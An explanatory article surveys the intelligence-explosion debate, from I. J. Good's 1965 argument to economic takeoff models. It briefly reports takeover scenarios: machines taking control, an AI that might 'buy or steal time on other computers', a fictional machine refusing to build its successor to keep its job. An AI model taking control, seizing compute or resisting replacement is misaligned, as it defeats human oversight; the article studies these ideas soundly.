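# The intelligence explosion: how AI that speeds up AI research could lead to a sudden jump to superintelligence, and what might slow it

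## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) progress, caused by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems help with the research that produces new AI systems. If each new system is better at that research than the one before, progress may keep speeding up. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, when no computer could do AI research. Today leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use AI throughout the work of building new models, and economists have begun trying to measure how strong the feedback loop is.

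Such an explosion could lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but it need not, because the term "explosion" describes how fast AI improves rather than the level it reaches. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several ways rapid progress could stop early. For example, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the training data may lack what a system would need to learn in some fields.

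### From idea to working model

To build a frontier model, researchers first propose changes such as a different structure for the neural network (the very large set of adjustable numbers that makes up the model), cleaner training text, or a better rule for adjusting the numbers. Nobody can reliably predict which changes will help, so researchers test them on small models that train quickly, then test the most promising ones on larger models. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, distinguishes these experimental or "derisking" runs from the final training run, which produces the version that a company releases.

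The final run is long. A data centre full of specialised chips feeds the model text and other data, and the model's numbers shift until it predicts well what comes next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that training runs can now take three months or more. (R&D is research and development. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, are among the paper's 22 authors, and so are senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

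Further training, called post-training, makes the resulting model useful. Trainers show the model examples of good answers. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work, the model also makes its own attempts and learns from whether they succeed. Developers can repeat this stage to improve the same model several times without retraining it from scratch.

Testers then measure what the model can do and probe it for dangerous behaviour, and the company's staff often work with it before customers do. Some models never reach customers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found three unreleased models in use inside Anthropic in 2026, with training runs that ended in July, in August to September and in September to October. This private stage matters most for the feedback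 loop, because a model can help build its successor as soon as staff start using it.

### Three uses of compute

Compute means computing power. AI companies use it for experiments, training runs and inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers or do research.

The final training run, which gets most of the public attention, takes a small share of spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material that models generate), among other things. This is an outside estimate for one company in one year. Using press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference.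 It derived the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue and profit margin, so that figure should reflect the cost of serving customers rather than the cost of running models for Anthropic's own research.

The division matters because an AI system that does research needs two of the three at once: inference compute to think and experiment compute to test its ideas. A company with a fixed stock of chips can only give more to one use by taking from another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a set of models by nine economists, separates the uses for this reason. In these models, training compute raises the AI model's ability, while experiment and inference compute both go into the search for better algorithms.

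### Algorithmic efficiency

AI also improves as researchers learn to get more out of the same chips. The standard measure of this is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company that needed 90 days to train a model can train an equally good one on the same chips in 45 days. Alternatively, it can train for the full 90 days and get a better model, one that would have taken 180 days with the old methods.

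Better algorithms have already made AI training much more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Between then and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of about 700, enough to shorten a 90-day run to roughly three hours. That means efficiency doubled about every nine months. Chan and colleagues use a much faster rate, a doubling about every 4.5 months, based on how models score across many benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The two rates are for different targets, one of which is a fixed and now very modest level of text prediction. The gap between them shows how much any estimate of software progress depends on the measure used.

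Some software improvements instead reduce the compute a trained model needs for inference, so the same chips can run more copies of it.

### The loop

Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism in two steps. First, AI systems enlarge the research workforce by taking on more of the tasks and doing them faster and better. Second, that larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

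Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. Frontier companies now employ researchers in the thousands. The estimate starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day, a token being a fragment of text about the size of a short word. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a factor of ten either way.

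The calculation assumes that AI systems match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI devotes all its inference compute to research, leaving none for customers. The 20 million AI researchers would have to share one company's compute for experiments, which would surely keep them from doing 20 million researchers' worth of work. The figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of research output, but it does show that the number of researchers would no longer be the scarce input.

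In the second step, the enlarged workforce finds better algorithms, data and code, which make the next model more capable or reduce the compute it needs, so the effective workforce grows further without new chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

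Engineers have long relied on a similar feedback loop, using computers to design better computer chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI differs because it could take over a growing share of the work, and eventually perhaps all of it, whereas a chip-design tool speeds up a few tasks and leaves the rest to people. Even then, each round of improvement would come faster than the last only if the workforce grew faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

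### Why software can move faster than hardware

AI could also improve chips or the factories that make them. But a better chip design has to be manufactured and then installed in new data centres, which takes years. A company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it is ready, on machines that are already running. Most recent work therefore concentrates on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code without more or better chips.

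The time one round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time, varies widely. In his examples, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI system could redesign its own scaffold, the ordinary program around a model that gives it tasks and tools, in seconds. Ord doubts that the seconds-long loops would get far alone, since a scaffold is a tiny part of what makes a system good at research. As long as each new model needs a fresh three-month training run, a round of the software loop takes months. That is still faster than building a chip factory, but the speed advantage of software is smaller than it first looks.

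### Linear, exponential and singular growth

People use "exponential" for anything fast, but understanding the disputes over intelligence explosions requires finer distinctions. The table below shows a quantity that starts at 1 and grows under four different rules.

| Type of growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
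| Exponential | Doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential | Multiplies by 2, then by 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Singular | First doubling takes two years, each later one half as long as the last | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | Infinite | None |

The singular row follows a toy example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The curve grows slowly for most of that time. After three years it is level with linear growth, and it passes 1,024 only about a day and a half before the fourth year ends. The curve in the row above grows far faster for nearly the whole period, but its value is finite at every date.

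Economists' models have tended not to distinguish between these last two rows, because they usually rely on a formula in which all growth faster than exponential is also singular. Ord shows that this is a result of the formula and isn't true in general. He also knows of no one in the field who expects a real quantity of this kind to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation would fit for a while and then fail as some limit took hold.

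The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly linear rate in Elo points, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. AI ability has no agreed unit, so a claim that it is growing "exponentially" means little until one knows which measure is being used.

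### Three definitions

Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it would design better machines, until human intelligence "would be left far behind". He described a cause and an outcome but no speed, so by his definition the process could take a week or a century.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a much stricter definition, reserving the term for the last row of the table, where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Any growth that met the second definition would also meet the first, because it would at some point compress years of progress into months and then into days. But plenty of very fast growth would meet only the first.

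Here, "intelligence explosion" has the meaning Chan and colleagues give it, and "singular growth" refers to the stricter case. The wider meaning better fits the reasons people care about the subject. Ord points out that if AI made research run at a steady ten times its former speed, each year would bring a decade of progress and most of the accompanying dangers, even though the growth curve would never reach infinity. The wider meaning is also somewhat vague. Chan and colleagues admit that they have no precise test for when an explosion has begun, and any such test would need an agreed measure of "a year of progress".

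Cunningham and colleagues focus mostly on a more modest idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or compute. This acceleration may last only a short time. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, so the two papers are closer than their definitions suggest. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill gave up the popular phrase "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because they found some writers using it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others for growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself with no human help.

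Under any of these definitions, the loop has to overcome the same obstacles: diminishing returns to research, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs.

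## What did I. J. Good argue, and does his conclusion follow?

Good made his argument for an intelligence explosion in one short paragraph, without addressing any of these obstacles. It comes near the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about how brains store memories and meanings. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

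The passage, which Gizmodo has called "a simple and elegant proof", needs a further premise to show that an explosion would follow, and much of the later debate is about whether that premise is true.

### Forerunners

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and Turing voiced part of the idea in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Turing's view that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser traces the more specific idea of an explosion to a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958.

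In the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million. Its owners could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He also expected little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was near a "critical size". The world would therefore pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

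In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the route in more detail. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good also described how fast progress would then be, which the 1965 paper does not. By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed, with medicine making giant strides every month.

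### The machine Good expected

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought the first one would probably be a vast artificial neural network with access to a conventional computer and a large information store. It would have to do an enormous number of things at once, as the brain does, and he suggested connecting its artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters. Its teachers would train it by reward and punishment, much as people teach a child. It would need to be very good with ordinary language so that they could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. Companies now build AI models in broadly this way, though without the radio transmitters.

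Good's dates were much too early. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. These misses are evidence that he was a poor forecaster, but they don't refute his argument, which is about what would happen after such a machine existed.

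Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

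Good was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because it might make humanity redundant. He said it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That condition leaves people depending on the machine for advice on controlling it. The explosion would not require docility, since a machine that ignored its makers could still build successors. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, objected in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than people are the tools of rabbits.

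### The missing premise

Good moves quickly from a machine that outdoes every human designer to a series of machines, each better than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the step in 2010. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. That successor will be an even better designer, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each later machine.

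Good compared his machine with any one person, but designing a modern AI model takes many people, and a machine that beats each of them might not beat all of them working together. This is a small difficulty, because running many copies of the machine would probably solve it. The larger difficulty is that the reasoning shows only that each machine can be better than the last, not by how much. The table gives three possibilities for a machine that starts at 1, using figures that only illustrate the arithmetic.

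| Gain in successive rounds | After 1 round | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%... | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.59 | 117 | Grows without limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.56 | Grows without limit, ever more slowly |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Levels off at about 1.21 |

In the bottom row, every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. In the middle row, the gains shrink more slowly and growth never quite stops, but doubling takes more than 600 rounds, compared with eight when gains hold steady at 10%.

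A series of improvements can level off and still produce an enormous rise. The gains in the bottom row halve each time. If each gain were instead 90% as large as the one before, the series would level off at about 2.7 times the starting point. If each were 99% as large, it would level off at about 17,000 times. So to show that the process stops anywhere near human ability, a critic has to show that returns diminish quickly enough, not just that they diminish.

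Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses human intelligence, so the first one would leave humans far behind regardless of what it went on to design. The size of the gains therefore matters most on the way from a roughly human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one. Good offered little about that stretch beyond his guess about doubling the cost.

In his 1962 essay, Good allowed that machines might hit a "ceiling" and remain fantastically useful but uninspired by the standards of gifted people, though he thought the odds were against it. Such a ceiling would prevent an intelligence explosion from starting. He came closer to the gap in his argument in an endnote, which suggests that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can grow too large. An editor added that some problems might be so hard that even a very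 good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Good mentioned neither possibility when he wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers split the argument into three stages: people will build human-level AI, human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualified every stage with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, and his examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

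Good knew of disinclination from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He thought such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. Active prevention is different because governments or companies might decide to stop the work even if it could succeed.

Chalmers separately discussed three structural obstacles: intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level, people might fall just short of the ability needed to start the process, or returns might diminish, as in the bottom row of the table.

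To rule out diminishing returns, Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can make a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, the gains never shrink and the top row applies. Good needed this premise, and Chalmers argued that it was, if anything, too cautious, because a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs and a larger gain next time. As evidence, he said that Turing's design ability was only a fairly small step above an average person's, yet it let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

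### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges this premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that its defenders assume extraordinary growth without the evidence to support it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

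Thorstad points out that the Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns would hold up over many rounds of improvement. The example also relies on equating intelligence with design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Thorstad finds a similar weakness in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes plausible ways to improve a new AI system quickly, such as training it on a larger library. Thorstad accepts that early improvements of this kind might come fast but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long.

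Fast growth often stops, as the history of world population illustrates. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model of 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. For AI, Thorstad expects several things to slow growth:

- Good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. The scarcity is in the pond, so artificial researchers would face it too.
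- A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, more of them in the same space means more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

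To support the last point, Thorstad cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

### How far the objections reach

The criticism of the Turing example is right, because one early success cannot support a claim about every later round. Anyone who relies on proportionality needs better evidence for it.

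The other objections are strongest against the hypothesis as Thorstad states it, in which growth continues over several orders of magnitude. An intelligence explosion in the wider sense could be much smaller. Thorstad's example of a bottleneck leaves room for a tenfold speed-up, which would qualify. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know. Even a modest advance over the best human researchers could be important. The physical limits he describes mostly concern hardware, so they would slow a software-driven explosion less directly, though better software would still need chips.

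Whether gains in performance look slow depends on the measure. The chess and Go results are in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which exponential improvement looks linear. This objection applies to only two of the five fields. Thorstad also invited defenders to produce a plausible measure on which ability grows exponentially and said that none had done so. METR has since produced a candidate, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But the compute used to build those models was also growing exponentially, so the trend doesn't show that ability rises in proportion to inputs.

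Diminishing returns are the most serious objection because they bear most directly on the premise missing from Good's argument. The best reply accepts that ideas become harder to find, which Thorstad himself observes is already an assumption in many models of an intelligence explosion. The outcome then depends on whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Most industries have to get extra researchers from outside, but successful AI research can supply its own.

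### A condition instead of a certainty

Cunningham and colleagues state this as a condition. They quote Good's sentence and reject the word "unquestionably" because improvements may become harder to find and because a scarce input, such as human labour or compute, may hold back the feedback loop. Good never claimed that growth would be singular, but both reasons apply even to explosions that fall well short of that. At most, his premises establish that a machine could do the research as well as people, not that progress would then speed up.

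In their basic model with AI researchers, progress accelerates without extra people or compute if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. That increase is the combined result of two effects. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make more capable models, which then do more of the research.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4%, that a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and that each 1% of capability adds 1% to the flow of improvements. The total is 1.2%, so progress accelerates. If the same rise made models only 0.5% more capable, the total would be 0.9%. Efficiency would keep rising, but its percentage growth rate would fall, much like in the middle row of the table. The strength of these effects can also change as research advances, so an acceleration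 might begin and later fade.

Good's argument therefore supports only the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which depends on quantities people can try to measure. Cunningham and colleagues make a first attempt using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for a model's ability, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. They stress that both figures are very uncertain, and they see signs that the second has been rising.

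## Did later writers expect a sudden jump or a gradual rise?

Cunningham and colleagues could attempt these estimates because AI already does some AI research. Earlier writers couldn't measure this, so they argued from human evolution, economic history and the record of other technologies. They disagreed most about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Intelligence explosion*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the debate, distinguishes a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one only by how fast AI reaches whatever limit stops its improvement. But the writers also disagreed about whether weaker AI would change the world first, and whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. A takeoff could last only a year and still follow a smooth curve, with many companies keeping pace.

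### Returns on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for a hard takeoff. He debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

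Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the problem as one of returns on investment. He asked how much an AI gains by working to improve its own thinking, and how much that gain adds to the next round. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is less than one, the reaction dies away, and if it is more than one, the reaction grows exponentially.

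The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round gains. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could have very short rounds, because it could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

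He also described what the world would look like if he were wrong. If k were well below 1, the result would be an "intelligence fizzle", in which each extra gain requires exponentially more work. For example, if returns followed a base-2 logarithm, a million units of work would produce about 20 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 20 units would add almost nothing. If k were just above 1, the result would be an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already reinvests its gains.

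Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle came from human evolution. If better minds were exponentially harder to find, each step towards the human brain should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that people had gained enormously from farming, science and computers but could not use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

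Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, answered in 2018 that natural selection did not select for scientific ability. Technology was a by-product of other changes, so its sudden appearance is little evidence of what happens when engineers try to make every version of a product more useful than the last. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the human case still shows that a fairly small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities at once. He said that chimpanzee brains have nearly the same design as human brains, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

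The evolutionary evidence counts against the most pessimistic version of diminishing returns, at least for brains up to the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens beyond that level, or about how quickly AI researchers use up good ideas, since evolution did not work through ideas in order of difficulty.

### Hanson's shared growth

Hanson expected AI to advance as most technologies do, through many small innovations by many people and firms. No single insight would be worth much. A company with a somewhat better AI system would still depend on other companies for most of its tools, parts and knowledge, and its rivals would copy or buy what worked. He pointed out that farming and industry had spread in this way. Both made the world economy grow much faster, and their pioneers did well, but no single village or factory took over the world.

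Hanson still expected fast change. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson had predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year, driven largely by software copies of human brains. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would be growing. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, though he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

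Hanson's best argument is that one human-level AI would be a tiny addition to an economy of billions of people, so for some time everyone else's work would contribute far more to AI progress than the AI's own. That is convincing for the economy as a whole, but AI research is a much smaller field, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Its systems could then soon contribute more to AI progress than the rest of the world, unless they ran short of something else, such as compute for experiments.

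In response to the historical pattern, Yudkowsky argued that earlier spurts spread because people could learn from each other while their brains stayed the same. An AI project, he argued, could use its gains to improve its own ability directly and keep its methods secret. Whether that would give the project a decisive lead depends partly on the shape of the growth curve, which Nick Bostrom tried to describe in *Superintelligence*.

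### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence rises twice as fast if O doubles and half as fast if R doubles.

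Suppose the AI does all the work of improving itself, so that O equals I, and its intelligence starts at 1. If recalcitrance stays at 1, then dI/dt = I. The solution is I = e^t, where t is time in years, so intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every eight months.

Now suppose improvement gets easier as the system becomes more intelligent, so that R = 1/I. Then dI/dt = I², so I = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, and intelligence becomes infinite after one year. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out and growth is linear, as the bottom row of the table shows.

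| Recalcitrance | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 0.9 years | 0.99 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | Infinite |
| Constant (R = 1) | 1 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| Rises with intelligence (R = I) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 |

These curves matter to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. If two projects follow the same curve, one a month behind the other, exponential growth keeps the leader about 9% ahead. With singular growth, the leader is 17% ahead after six months, twice as capable with a month to go, and more than five times as capable with a week to go. So a small lead can become a huge one, but only if growth is faster than exponential and rivals can't copy the leader's work first.

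Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting minutes to days, or months to years, was more likely than one lasting decades. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his chapter on the subject, he expected optimization power (the work applied to improving the AI) to grow as people put more effort into a promising project. It would grow faster after a "crossover", when most of the improvement starts to come from the AI itself. He also expected recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the AI) to fall, partly because of "overhangs", stocks of existing hardware or written knowledge that a new system could suddenly use.

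*Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that a system can use up an overhang only once, and that developers may already have done so by the time AI reaches human level. If they have, the case for a fast takeoff would rest almost entirely on the growth in optimization power. This is a good objection, particularly now that companies train models on vast collections of text.

A more basic weakness is that the equation can't be wrong, because recalcitrance is whatever number makes its two sides agree. The equation therefore organises the argument without predicting anything. Bostrom also gave no unit for intelligence, so the shape of the curve depends on the scale chosen, as it does with chess ratings.

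### Christiano's test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on the economy, because he wanted one that did not depend on how anyone measures intelligence. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first.

Christiano expected a gradual rise because people can usually build a worse version of a technology before they can build a good one. If a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be almost as useful, it should already have transformed the economy by the time the more powerful one arrives. Christiano thought this pattern had held for most technologies, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his long 2021 argument with Yudkowsky, describes him as taking over the gradualist side from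 Hanson. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Suppose annual growth rose from today's 3% to 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and then 100% in successive years. Output would have more than doubled in the four years before the final one, so this would count as slow, even though annual growth had risen from 3% to 100% in five years.

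Christiano used "slow" to mean smooth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* adds that a smooth takeoff might reach superintelligence sooner than a sudden one, because useful early systems would already be speeding up AI research and attracting money.

Yudkowsky objected that a system nearly as good as a later one may be far less useful. It might contain 95% of the later system's ideas and have much less than 10% of its effect, if the last few ideas carry the later system over some threshold. He also rejected economic output as a measure, because regulation and slow adoption could keep even very capable AI from showing up in economic statistics. He expected the economy to grow at roughly its usual rate until AI abruptly ended the world.

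The second objection is the stronger one. An AI company could use its best models to improve their successors for months before the rest of the economy adopted any of them. The world could then fail Christiano's test even if AI improved smoothly, with useful weaker systems at every stage.

### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to estimate the length of a takeoff with a simulation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough compute to run all the AI workers.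 Davidson's takeoff therefore ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins.

The model combines chips and algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute. A company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency has twice the effective compute on the same chips. Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to get from 20% to 100%. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

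He had only weak evidence for this figure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be needed, or about 90,000 times the compute. He got a smaller number by comparing people's brains. If a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points, one ten times larger would add about 120, which he thought would be enough. Training an AI system ten times larger might take 100 times the compute. He described this calculation as "extrapolating heroically".

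Next, he estimated how fast developers would close the gap. With human effort and spending alone, a simple calculation gave eight years, and a more careful one gave about 12. When he let AI help with research and raise economic output along the way, the estimate fell to about five years. He then ran the model many times with different inputs, some of which made AI research easier to automate than other work. The median takeoff was about three years. Takeoff took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

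Davidson expected the next stage, from AI that matches human professionals at everything to superintelligence, to take less than a year. Algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and fully automated research would increase the effort going into better algorithms more than tenfold. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a commentary on the model, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

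The simulation can't show whether progress will be smooth, because Davidson assumed it would be. Ability in the model rises continuously with effective compute, so a late discovery that suddenly makes AI much more capable cannot happen. He also left out shortages of training data and most delays in deploying new systems. In his own overall estimate, he widened the range to account for some of these omissions but kept the median at three years.

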